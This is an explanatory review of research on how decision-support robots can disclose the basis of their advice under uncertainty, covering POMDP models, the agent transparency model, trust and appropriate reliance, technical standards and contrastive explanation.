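# Explaining Robot Decisions Under Uncertainty: Variables, Data Bias, Number of Options, Confidence and Weights

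## What the robot knows and what it could tell

A decision-support robot senses and reasons about a situation and advises a person, the decision maker, who makes the final choice. It may scout a building, check a patient's medicines or plan a route. Its advice is usually a recommendation, the one option or assessment it presents as best. Because sensors err and conditions change, some recommendations are wrong, and the decision maker has to judge which. The robot can help by naming the variables behind its advice (any quantities that enter its reasoning, such as a sensor reading or a patient's age), warning of bias in its data, and reporting how many options it considered, how confident it is, and how it weighted goals and probabilities.

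*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes a test case in which a robot could do most of this. In a simulation that participants played in a web browser, a person and a scout robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building first, using a detector for nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons, a camera that can spot gunmen, and a microphone that listens for conversations. It then declares the building safe or dangerous. The person decides whether to put on protective gear before going in, which takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. If the person enters a dangerous building without it, they are fatally injured and the team has to restart its search of the whole town.

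### Where the uncertainty comes from

The scout robot's sensors are noisy. Its chemical detector will probably react if chemicals are present, but it can miss them or raise a false alarm. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats noisy measurement as intrinsic to robots working in the physical world, along with imperfect movement and surroundings that nobody can model exactly.

Even a good sensor cannot detect some facts. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to move an oil container without knowing how full it is. A nearly empty container may fall over when the robot grips it from the side. Different situations can also produce the same reading, so the robot cannot tell them apart. For example, an empty house and a house with a gunman behind a closed door look the same on camera.

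Outcomes are uncertain too. When the scout robot says a building is safe, the effect on the person's health depends on what is inside and on whether the person follows the advice.

The last source is the data. Before a robot can plan, it needs probabilities for how the world behaves and how its sensors respond. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022), a survey of the field, explains that an expert writes these down or the robot learns them from examples. But *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers usually train the models that recognise human actions on a limited set of actions, so a robot can misread an action its training didn't cover.

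### The model, part by part

Wang and colleagues modeled the scout robot's reasoning as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means the next situation depends only on the present one and what the robot does now. "Partially observable" means the robot never sees the whole situation. *Generalized Object Search* (2023) traces the idea to work on control systems between 1965 and 1973, and its arrival in robotics to a 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues. A POMDP has six parts, and Wang and colleagues wrote a sentence template for each that the robot fills in from its own numbers.

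The *states* are the possible combinations of relevant facts: where the robot and the person are, the person's health, the time spent so far, and whether a building holds gunmen or chemicals. The robot can observe locations without error, but it can't do the same for danger, so it can report danger only as a probability, such as "I am 67% confident about this assessment."

The *actions* are the robot's choices about where to move next and whether to declare a building safe. The corresponding sentence is just the declaration, "I think the doctor's office is safe."

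The *transition probabilities* give the chance that an action leads from one state to another. To fill in this template, the robot multiplies the probability of each possible state by the chance that someone without gear would be injured in it, then adds the results. It can then warn that going in unprotected carries "a 33% probability that you will be injured."

The *observations* are the readings the sensors can return, as in "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." The *observation model* gives the probability of each reading in each state, including the rates of misses and false alarms. The robot can use it to explain how reliable its sensors are, as in "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time."

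The *reward* assigns each state a single number. Explored buildings and a healthy teammate raise it, and elapsed time lowers it. Each objective's goal weight determines how much it counts. The template for explaining rewards is cruder than the others. The robot computes the expected reward separately for safety and for speed, then picks a ready-made phrase based on whether the result is positive or negative, such as that the gear "will slow you down a little". The listener learns whether an action helps or hurts each goal, but not how heavily the robot weighted that goal.

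Since the state is partly hidden, the robot works with a *belief*, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states. It revises the belief after every reading by Bayes' rule. With P for the transition probabilities and O for the observation model, the rule reads:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ η

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is the action the robot has just taken, o is the reading it received, and b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′. Dividing by η, the overall probability of the reading, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

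The following example applies the rule to invented figures. Suppose that 15% of buildings hold gunmen, that gunmen are the only danger, that the camera misses them 30% of the time, and that it never raises a false alarm. If the camera detects nobody, the probability of gunmen falls from 15% to 0.15 × 0.30 ÷ (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85), which is 5.0%. The robot could then declare the building safe with 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues caution in a footnote that probability and confidence are generally different concepts and that they use one to approximate the other. Calibration concerns whether a robot that states 95% confidence is in fact right 95% of the time.

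To choose an action, the robot looks for the one with the highest value of

R(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′)

The first term is the reward the robot expects immediately. The second is the reward it expects later, averaged over the readings it might get next, with the discount factor γ making later rewards count for less. The scout robot estimates how each of the two declarations would probably affect the person's health and the time taken, then picks the better one.

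Participants in the experiment read only some of these sentences. Depending on the version of the robot, they read the declaration alone or with sensor readings or a confidence figure. One version added the phrases about danger and delay. No version gave the injury probability or the camera's error rate.

### When "safe" is bad advice

The person at the door faces a small version of the robot's problem. Gear costs 60 seconds whatever the building holds. Going in without it costs nothing if the building is safe and a restart if it is not. The length of a restart depends on how many buildings the team has already searched, so take 900 seconds as an assumed average, and assume also that the gear protects completely. If p is the probability of danger, going in unprotected costs 900p seconds on average. Gear pays when

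900p > 60, that is, when p > 60/900, or about 6.7%.

Suppose the robot reports that the building is safe and that it is 78% confident. That leaves a 22% chance of danger and an expected loss of 0.22 × 900 = 198 seconds, more than three times the time the gear takes. The person should therefore put the gear on, despite the robot's report. With these times, leaving it off makes sense only when the robot's confidence is above 93.3%.

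The robot's declaration is not exactly false, because the building is more likely safe than dangerous, but it is bad advice if the person takes it to mean "skip the gear". A robot that maximised expected reward using the person's own penalties for lost time and injury would call the building dangerous at a 22% chance of danger. If it says "safe", either it is naming the more likely state or it is trading seconds against injuries at a different rate from the person (a change in its goal weights would move the threshold). The person can't tell which from the word alone. Given the 78% chance that the building is safe, the person can work out whether to use the gear, if they know the penalties and trust the figure.

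The time lost to gear and injuries matters as much as the robot's confidence. *Is It My looks?*, by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, uses a later version of the simulation in which protective gear takes 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off, and an injury adds a three-minute delay. The threshold for wearing gear is therefore a 22.2% chance of danger (40/180). With the same message, "safe, 78% confident", the two choices are now nearly equal, since going in without gear loses an expected 39.6 seconds and wearing it takes 40. The person can't avoid the decision by always wearing gear, because the mission allows ten minutes for fifteen buildings and wearing it in every one would use all of that time.

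### What the model leaves out

Three of the five disclosures have a home in the POMDP, and two do not.

| Disclosure | Where the POMDP holds it | What the scout robot could state |
|---|---|---|
| Variables used | States and observations | Which sensors detected what |
| Data bias | Nowhere | Only the error rate that it assumes for a sensor |
| Number of options considered | Nowhere; the actions are a menu, with no count of what the search examined | Nothing |
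| Confidence | The belief | The probability that its assessment is right |
| Weights on goals and probabilities | Reward for the goals; belief and transition probabilities for the outcomes | Which way each goal pulls, and the chance of injury |

Data bias is a systematic difference between the data a robot learned from, or senses, and the situation in which people use it. The observation model includes the camera's error rate, but that rate comes from the designers or the training data and can be wrong. Suppose the camera misses gunmen 60% of the time in this town, perhaps because the buildings are darker than those in the training images, while the model still uses 30%. After a clear camera image, the robot computes a 5.0% chance of danger and reports 95% confidence, which is enough to leave the gear off. With the true miss rate, the chance is 9.6%, and the person should wear the gear. The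 robot's arithmetic is correct, and every quantity in the model is the same as it would be if the camera were as good as assumed, so no template can report the error.

Most POMDP work assumes that the probabilities in the model are known. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024) calls this unrealistic for robots that work with people. Its robot uses a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, which treats the transition and observation probabilities as uncertain and revises them during the interaction. A scout robot built this way could report that its estimate of the camera's error rate rests on little evidence. Such reports would reveal scarce data more reliably than biased data, because ten thousand training images of well-lit rooms would make the robot very confident in an error rate that does not hold in the dark.

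The number of options considered is missing for a different reason. It depends on the solver, the program that searches for a good action, whereas the POMDP only defines the problem. In a full search, each step ahead multiplies the number of branches by the number of actions times the number of possible readings. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has three actions and two readings, which gives 7,776 branches at the fifth step and about 60 million at the tenth. Practical solvers therefore sample. One that the survey describes examines a preset number of random scenarios, while many others, as Kurniawati notes, stop when the planning time runs out. The same robot with the same beliefs could therefore truthfully report a larger count on a faster computer, even though the person at the door would still have the same two options, gear or no gear.

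A designer who wants the robot to disclose either of these has to keep a separate record. For the first, the record has to show where the training data came from, and for the second, what the solver examined.

### Trust, compliance and appropriate reliance

Whether this information helps depends on what people do with it, which researchers measure in several easily confused ways. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Compliance is a behaviour, measured as the share of decisions in which the person follows the robot's recommendation. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

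Two people can have the same compliance even if one judges the robot's recommendations much better than the other. If a robot is right about 12 of 15 buildings and two people each reject three of its recommendations, both have a compliance of 80%. But if one rejects the three wrong recommendations and the other rejects three right ones, the first decides correctly at all 15 buildings and the second at only nine. Compliance also counts decisions people would have made without the robot. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) criticises agreement-based measures for this weakness. Some experimenters avoid it by recording the person's answer before and after the advice.

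In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill explicitly want people to know when to trust an unreliable robot and when not to. They do not simply want more trust, even though people who distrust a good robot waste it. In the later simulation with the three-minute penalty, adding a confidence figure raised average trust from 2.99 to 5.07 on a seven-point scale, but compliance fell from 89.3% to 78.9%. A designer who looked only at the trust questionnaire would have expected compliance to rise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

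More compliance is no better as a goal, though it can look like success. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a screen-based aid whose advice was right in 75% of trials. Between two of its interface conditions, the rate at which people followed correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. They were more willing to follow advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. Correct responses rose from about 62% to 67% of trials, still below the 75% they would have reached by following every piece of advice without reading it.

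*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises this separation. It defines reliance as the probability of following the recommendation, and treats failure to tell situations apart as a separate source of loss. It measures both against the payoff of a rational decision maker facing the same task. The calculation at the door is such a benchmark. Someone who goes in without gear at a 22% danger may be following the robot too readily, or may have listened carefully but not seen what 78% implies when an injury costs fifteen times as much as the gear. More scepticism might correct the first mistake, but the second calls for clearer information about the risk and the cost of an injury.

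### Three views of what to disclose

Under full disclosure, the robot states everything its advice rests on: readings, error rates, confidence, weights, and the origins of its data. The first argument for this is that a person can hardly allow for the faulty camera if nobody has mentioned it. Under need-based disclosure, the robot states only what could change the decision at hand. At the door, it might say only that the danger is 22% and that gear is worth using above 6.7%. On the third view, the robot makes no recommendation. It describes the options and their consequences, a certain loss of 60 seconds or a 22% chance of a restart, without using the word "safe".

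The views differ first on what people can do with extra information. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of how robots explain their plans, warns that an explanation drawn from a robot's internal model may be of little use to listeners who don't share that model, and most don't. The views also differ on who decides what is relevant. A robot that filters its report has to know how bad each possible mistake would be for the person, and the 6.7% threshold is wrong for anyone whose restart takes three minutes. Finally, they differ on whether a recommendation saves the decision maker effort that is better spent elsewhere or keeps them from weighing the evidence at all.

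## The case for disclosing everything the advice rests on

If a person enters a building because a robot called it safe, and somebody gets hurt, the person has to answer for the decision, not the robot. Supporters of full disclosure start from that responsibility. To answer for a choice, a decision maker has to be able to check the advice behind it, so she needs to know which sensor detected what, how often that sensor fails, and what the robot assumed where it had no reading. If the robot tells her only that the building is safe, she has no grounds for accepting or rejecting the advice.

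Letting her ask for more information helps only if she already knows what to ask about. A person who has never heard that the camera performs badly in dark rooms will not ask how dark the room was. The robot can't reliably pick out the important facts for her either, because their importance may depend on something she knows and it doesn't. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, repeats an example from a 2013 paper by Lyons in which a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who learns that the ground sensors are no longer reliable has good reason to doubt the robot, provided she knows that it uses them, and nobody could have known in advance that this would be the fact that mattered.

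*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives a similar example from planning. An agent (a robot or program that plans or acts with some independence) builds its plan around three constraints. The operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them is unimportant, so she can tell the agent to ignore it and plan again. But if the agent shows her only the finished plan, she may never realise that a better one was available.

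In its strongest form, the argument for full disclosure is that the person and the robot each hold part of the relevant knowledge, and neither can tell alone which parts will fit together. The argument is weaker when the person has no relevant knowledge that the robot lacks, since she then has little to combine with what it discloses.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, want trust to match the system's reliability, as Wang and colleagues do. They explicitly decline to make the more familiar argument that openness earns trust.

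### The agent transparency model

Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida set out what an agent should disclose. They treat transparency as how well the interface lets an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The operator supervises the agent and, in the experiments on choosing plans, is also the decision maker.

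Chen and colleagues based the structure of their model on Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which describes how people keep track of changing surroundings. For example, a fighter pilot first perceives three enemy aircraft, then infers their likely objective from their positions, then anticipates whether they will attack. Chen and colleagues ask what an agent would have to show an operator so that the operator could keep track of the agent in the same way, and they sort the answer into levels.

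- **Level 1, what the agent is doing.** Its current state, its goal and the action it proposes. For the scout robot: it has scanned the doctor's office and proposes to call it safe.
- **Level 2, why.** Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, including risks, limited resources and trade-offs between alternatives. For the scout robot: the chemical detector found nothing, the camera saw nobody, and protective gear would slow the search.
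- **Level 3, what it expects.** The consequences it predicts, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions, along with limitations such as its past record. For the scout robot: a 22% chance of danger, from a camera that sometimes misses people.

An agent can show all of this graphically instead of in text. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed display for choosing among several unmanned vehicles, in which a larger icon means that a vehicle will reach the target sooner and the icon's opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle, a choice that would look like a mistake on a plain map.

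The model covers the five disclosures unevenly. Variables and goal weights belong to level 2 and confidence to level 3. Alternatives are covered as part of trade-offs, although an agent could explain the trade-off between two plans without reporting how many it had examined. Data bias has no level of its own, but the record of past performance can expose it. For example, a count of the gunmen the camera missed in earlier searches would reveal a wrong error rate, but the scout robot's own calculations could not.

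The model also requires less than full disclosure. In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues regard their levels as separate aspects and do not think every situation calls for all of them. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough. They expected workload to rise with the amount of information, because operators have more to read, and recommended that the agent do some of the calculation for them. A supporter of full disclosure can use the model as a checklist of what to make available, but not to justify showing every item on the screen every time.

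In effect, Chen and colleagues want a transparent interface to produce appropriate reliance. They divide this into proper use (following correct advice) and correct rejection (overriding wrong advice and then choosing correctly). An operator can also reject wrong advice and then choose wrongly herself, which becomes more likely as the number of options grows.

### Choosing between two plans

Mercado and colleagues tested the model directly with simulated robots in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants played the operator of a mixed team of unmanned vehicles and gave orders through a computer interface. For every mission, a planning agent proposed a first-choice plan and a backup, and the participant picked one. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block.

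The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions, each time because it lacked information that participants had access to, such as the commander's intent or a piece of intelligence. According to Bhaskara, participants received four messages before each mission, two of them relevant to the task.

The simplest display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic with a wedge for each factor. The third added what the agent was unsure about, using transparent wedges and icons and short statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

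| Display | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct choices overall | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

Bhaskara gives the first two rates for the two fuller displays. The same rates for the simplest display follow from the increases reported in the review. The last two columns follow from the five right and three wrong recommendations in each block.

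Compliance hardly changes from one row to the next, but the share of correct choices rises by about 18 percentage points because people were better at choosing when to take the advice. Someone who accepted every first choice without reading anything would have been right in 62.5% of missions, and participants who saw only the plans did little better.

Adding the reasons raised both proper use and correct rejection. Adding the uncertainty raised correct rejection by another 14 points, but the change in proper use, from 87% to 89%, was not statistically reliable. A warning that the agent's information about the fog was uncertain seems to have made people check its plans without making them reject sound ones.

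These results support full disclosure, but the experiment's conditions suited it well. The agent failed only when the participant knew a fact it lacked, which is the division of knowledge the argument relies on. It was also wrong often enough to give people many errors to catch. The information it displayed to support its recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. A scout robot with an outdated error rate for its camera would display a false figure as if it were accurate, and the experiment did not test how people would cope with that.

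The design also doesn't establish how much of the disclosure people needed, because each display contained everything in the one before and nobody saw the uncertainty without the reasons. The single line about the fog might have been almost as useful on its own. Even the fullest display left out how many plans the agent had considered and where its data came from.

A later experiment with simulated vehicles gave similar results, except that greater transparency also slowed participants' responses. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants defended a base with a mixed team of vehicles. Again one display gave basic information, another added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest added the uncertainties in the agent's plans. Participants performed better with the more transparent displays, and their trust matched the agent's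 reliability more closely. They did not report a significantly higher workload. Stowers and colleagues attribute the slower responses to the time it takes to process more information and describe the drawback as small.

Bhaskara also reviews a 2016 study by Stowers and colleagues in which even the simplest display showed the agent's reasoning, including how heavily it weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The fullest version also showed what the agent didn't know and what it had assumed instead, such as that a search would find the missing man quickly. An operator could use local knowledge to dispute an assumption like that, which she couldn't do with a percentage. Participants followed correct advice most often with this version but rated it the least usable. The study reported no statistical tests for either result, so neither is strong evidence.

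Chen and Barnes, who helped devise the model, co-authored both the 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues and the 2020 one. The best evidence for the model therefore comes from the group that built it, though that is no reason to doubt the figures.

### What the workload figures can answer

Critics of full disclosure say that an operator with too much to read will miss the line that matters, or will stop reading and press the button. Earlier studies gave this worry some support, because greater transparency increased workload and slowed responses even as it improved performance and trust. Mercado and colleagues presented their experiment as an exception, since greater transparency did not increase response times or workload, whether self-reported or measured objectively.

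Other experiments had similar results. Selkowitz and colleagues simulated a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display while also watching the surroundings for threats. Workload was about the same with all four. When the experimenters paused the simulation to ask questions, participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state best with a display that included the robot's predictions, but adding uncertainty brought no further gain. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies based on the model, concludes that transparency can bring benefits without increasing workload.

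*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues that used an automated target classifier instead of a robot. Details of sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly and raised their trust, but decisions took longer and workload went up.

Several of the experiments with reassuring results used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding they found a task. An unchanged workload score is weak evidence that a display does no harm, because someone who ignores a text box can truthfully report that it added no effort. Ignoring the extra information can't fully explain the results of the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, since people who ignored it would not have caught so many more of the agent's errors. But in a simulated convoy experiment by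 Wright and colleagues, a further detail about the agent's reasons led people to accept more bad advice, and their workload scores did not change.

The amount of information also matters. The fullest displays in these experiments consisted of a graphic, a text box and a few short statements, which the designers had selected and arranged for the task. A planning robot that reported everything behind its advice could fill that screen many times over. The workload results show that people can handle a page of well-organised reasons, but they don't show whether people could handle a full report. Bhaskara notes that researchers had yet to find out whether time pressure or extra tasks would cancel the benefits.

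A rough calculation shows how much reading time a disclosure is worth. Return to the scout robot's building, where gear costs 60 seconds and an injury costs 900, and suppose that a warning about uncertainty helps there as much as it helped in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. Correct rejection rises by 14 points and proper use by 2. Each wrong "safe" that the person rejects saves 840 seconds (900 less the 60 for the gear), and each correct "safe" that she accepts instead of rejecting saves 60. If the robot's "safe" is wrong 5% of the time, the average saving per building is

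0.05 × 0.14 × 840 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 60 ≈ 7 seconds.

If it is wrong in three cases out of eight, like the planning agent, the same calculation gives about 45 seconds. A warning that takes 20 seconds to read would then be well worth reading when it comes from the unreliable robot, but not when it comes from the reliable one. The transferred rates are only illustrative, because people who rarely see errors may catch fewer of them. Still, the value of disclosure depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong and how serious a mistake is, and a policy of always disclosing everything takes neither into account.

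One reply is that the robot could still disclose everything without showing it all at the moment of decision. It could show the person at the door only part of the basis for its advice and keep the full basis available to anyone who asks. That removes most of the reading time, but it brings back the problem of the person who doesn't know what to ask, unless the short version at least mentions the robot's main limitations.

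### What technical standards ask for

Rule-makers have adopted parts of this view. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements for teams of people and robots into 21 kinds. The requirements come from 14 sources, including standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the International Organization for Standardization. One kind, "decision transparency", covers why a robot recommends an action and what would result from taking it.

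A NASA standard on human-system design comes closest to the case for disclosure: "Decision aid systems shall provide explanations and rationales, and consequences of potential actions." Another clause requires automated and robotic systems to report their current and projected states, with an assessment of the uncertainty. NASA's example is whether the battery will last for the distance ahead. A third requires a decision aid to notify the operator when a problem is "beyond the aid's capability".

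These clauses apply to robots. The one on system state explicitly mentions robotic systems, and the other two cover decision aids, which include robots that advise people on what to do. The FAA's design standard has a broader requirement that users should understand how an automated system works well enough to monitor it. A report from the research organisation MITRE covers machines from autonomous vehicles to software assistants.

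| Clause | Variables used | Data bias | Options considered | Confidence | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA: reasons for advice, and consequences of possible actions | Implied by the reasons | Not mentioned | No count | Not mentioned | Perhaps, as part of the reasons |
| NASA: present and expected state of the system | The robot's own condition | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | For the robot's future state, not its advice | Not mentioned |
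| NASA: notice that a problem exceeds the aid's capability | Not mentioned | Only if the aid can recognise the problem | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FAA: users understand how the system works | In general terms | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| MITRE: users can enter their priorities and change them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The person states hers to the robot |

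The clauses most strongly support disclosing reasons. A designer could satisfy the first one by having the robot mention dense fog on the route, and its wording wouldn't require the robot to add how sure it was or how many other routes it had tried. The MITRE clause lets the person tell the robot how she weighs speed against safety, whereas a supporter of full disclosure wants the robot to reveal how it weighs them. If the robot plans with her priorities, it has less to reveal, though she would still need some way to confirm that it had understood them.

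Mavridou and colleagues also counted how often each kind of requirement appears. Of the 361 requirements, 23 concern decision transparency and only three deal with a decision aid's limits. To test their categories, they assembled a second collection of 448 requirements from 19 other sources in six fields. It also contained 23 on decision transparency, but none on a decision aid's limits. The argument for disclosure is most persuasive for limitations that the decision maker doesn't know exist, and these are what the written requirements cover least.

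The gaps are larger in some fields than in others. None of the 61 requirements from emergency and first response concerns decision transparency, although a robot that searches buildings for danger belongs in that field. Healthcare has one out of 76, compared with 18 on interface design, so a team building a robot to check medicines would find much more guidance on presenting information than on explaining a recommendation. Aerospace has eight out of 61. These counts depend on which documents the researchers chose. They also don't measure influence, since many documents in the second collection were non-binding research papers, and a single mandatory requirement can change more designs than many suggestions in such papers.

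Most of the NASA, FAA and MITRE wording concerns what the system should provide to its operator. Mavridou and colleagues argue that the system's decisions should be transparent because the operator needs to make an informed decision. They add that the explanation should not significantly disrupt the operator's task, which limits how much the system should explain.

The decision often affects someone other than the robot's operator. When a doctor changes a patient's prescription on a robot's advice, a clause that entitles the doctor to an explanation gives the patient nothing directly. The doctor can pass the reasons on to the patient only if the robot provided them.

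Support staff also have a claim to disclosure. Another NASA clause requires automated and robotic systems to record their operational and performance data and make them available to ground support personnel as well as the crew. These records are a more promising place to look for data bias than anything the robot could announce during a mission. The person at the door has one scan and perhaps a minute to think about it, but a technician can compare six months of scans with what the search teams found and notice that the camera fails in dark buildings.

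A buyer needs the information even earlier, before anyone relies on the robot. Mavridou and colleagues intend their taxonomy partly for finding gaps in a draft specification. A fire service could check its contract against the 21 kinds of requirement and notice that it doesn't specify what the robot must do when a building is unlike any it was designed for. The service could then ask the manufacturer which buildings the training images came from. Operators should not have to raise that question for the first time when they arrive at a building.

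## The case for saying only what the decision maker needs

Need-based disclosure leaves out whatever couldn't change the decision maker's choice. The scout robot should mention the camera fault that raises the danger from 5.0% to 9.6%, because the increase crosses the 6.7% threshold for wearing gear. It can leave out a fault that raises the danger from 22% to 30%, since she should wear the gear either way. Reading about that fault would take time and might distract her from something that matters.

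Supporters add that people already explain things to each other like this, and they usually cite Tim Miller's review of social-science research on explanation. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) summarises the review as finding that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that this contrast matters more to them than probabilities or a full list of causes. Someone who asks a colleague why she took the stairs wants to hear that the lift is broken. She wouldn't mention that the building has stairs, though that is also a cause.

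The philosopher Paul Grice described similar expectations in conversation. Under his maxims, speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the exchange requires but no more (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*). In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) applies the maxims to artificial agents, whose explanations should ideally be concise, reliable, relevant and understandable. A listener who expects relevance may also read too much into a routine disclosure. If the scout robot mentions its microphone's error rate at every door, a newcomer could reasonably think the microphone is faulty.

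A message can also break Grice's maxims by giving too little information, so shorter isn't always better. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied how people strike this balance, using on-screen mazes and no robot. Fifty people who could see the whole maze wrote directions for a partner who could see only the area nearby. They wrote much more for mazes full of corridors and dead ends, where a wrong turn has worse consequences, but no more for long routes than for short ones. A program then simulated a listener following each message and scored how well the listener did. That score predicted how helpful other people found the messages, while word count barely did. A robot that follows this example would give longer explanations where mistakes have worse consequences.

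Explanations visibly take up people's attention. *Less or More* (2025) tested a screen-based aid on very small devices and found that people took longer to choose when it explained its recommendations. Structured explanations caused less than half the delay of unstructured ones and improved understanding nearly as much.

### Answering "why this rather than that?"

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a procedure for contrastive explanation. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that reasons with beliefs about the world, goals, and plans it has committed to. Its options form a tree in which goals branch into alternative ways of achieving them. In Winikoff's example, the agent's goal is to get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. To use the kitchen, the agent needs a staff card, either its own or someone else's.

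Suppose the agent fetches its own card and someone asks why. The full answer has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, the colleague with the office coffee was out, it preferred its own card to another person's, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop. If the person asks why it didn't take a colleague's card, the agent filters that list in three steps.

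1. It removes every goal that both actions would have served. Either card leads to kitchen coffee, so that goal explains nothing.
2. It removes the conditions that made earlier actions possible. By asking about this action, the person implies that nothing before it was surprising.
3. It finds the point in the tree where the two actions part, and keeps only the reasons that apply from there on. The shop and the office drop out.

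The two remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. When the person names no alternative, the agent considers every valid one and keeps any reason that would appear in at least one answer.

Winikoff tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full answer contained more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive answer stopped getting longer, so it left out more reasons as decisions became more complex.

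He then ran an online survey about two imaginary robots, a pancake maker and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. Participants read three scenarios for each robot, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. They trusted the robots more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. When participants later compared the two kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios, the full version in two others, and neither clearly in the last two.

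In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less sure that the robot had acted correctly than people who had read nothing. Participants preferred the full explanation in these same two scenarios, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the version that did worst. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. He counts the lost confidence as harm because he regards the robots in his scenarios as trustworthy. If a robot were often wrong, some of that doubt would be useful, but the survey didn't test whether people could tell a good action from a bad one.

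A contrastive answer can also address the wrong contrast. In one pancake scenario, the explanation covered why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. The filter removed the fact that the pancake was ready to turn, which may have been what people wanted to know.

Chen, Boggess and Feng found a further problem when they shortened explanations of a simulated robot's route. Their method explains only the critical steps, where the choice of action makes a large difference:

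best expected result − worst expected result > α

The designer sets the threshold α. At one square of the example map, going east means an expected 5.7 squares of travel and going south 9.7. The gap of 4 makes the square critical when α is zero. In an online survey of 100 people, explaining only the critical steps saved time compared with listing every step, but it lowered people's trust and their own ratings of how well they understood. The full list was preferred by 58% and the selective one by 26%. Adding a reason, such as that a move led to the shortest route, raised both understanding and trust. The participants had no decision to make and no deadline, so the extra time a complete list took mattered little to them. Still, the robot's assurance that all other decisions led to equivalent routes was not enough in this survey, so a robot that leaves things out may need to show people that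 the omitted parts don't matter.

### When the robot should explain

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, propose that a robot should explain itself when its action is surprising. They surveyed 33 people from academic institutions about an imaginary kitchen robot, shown in a still picture with written scenarios. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale more than tripled the odds that a participant wanted an explanation.

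The participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5. Naming the action alone scored 1.5, and naming the overall goal scored 1.6. The circumstances that led to the action scored 4.4. Adding an unnecessary action to those circumstances lowered the score to 4.1, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.9.

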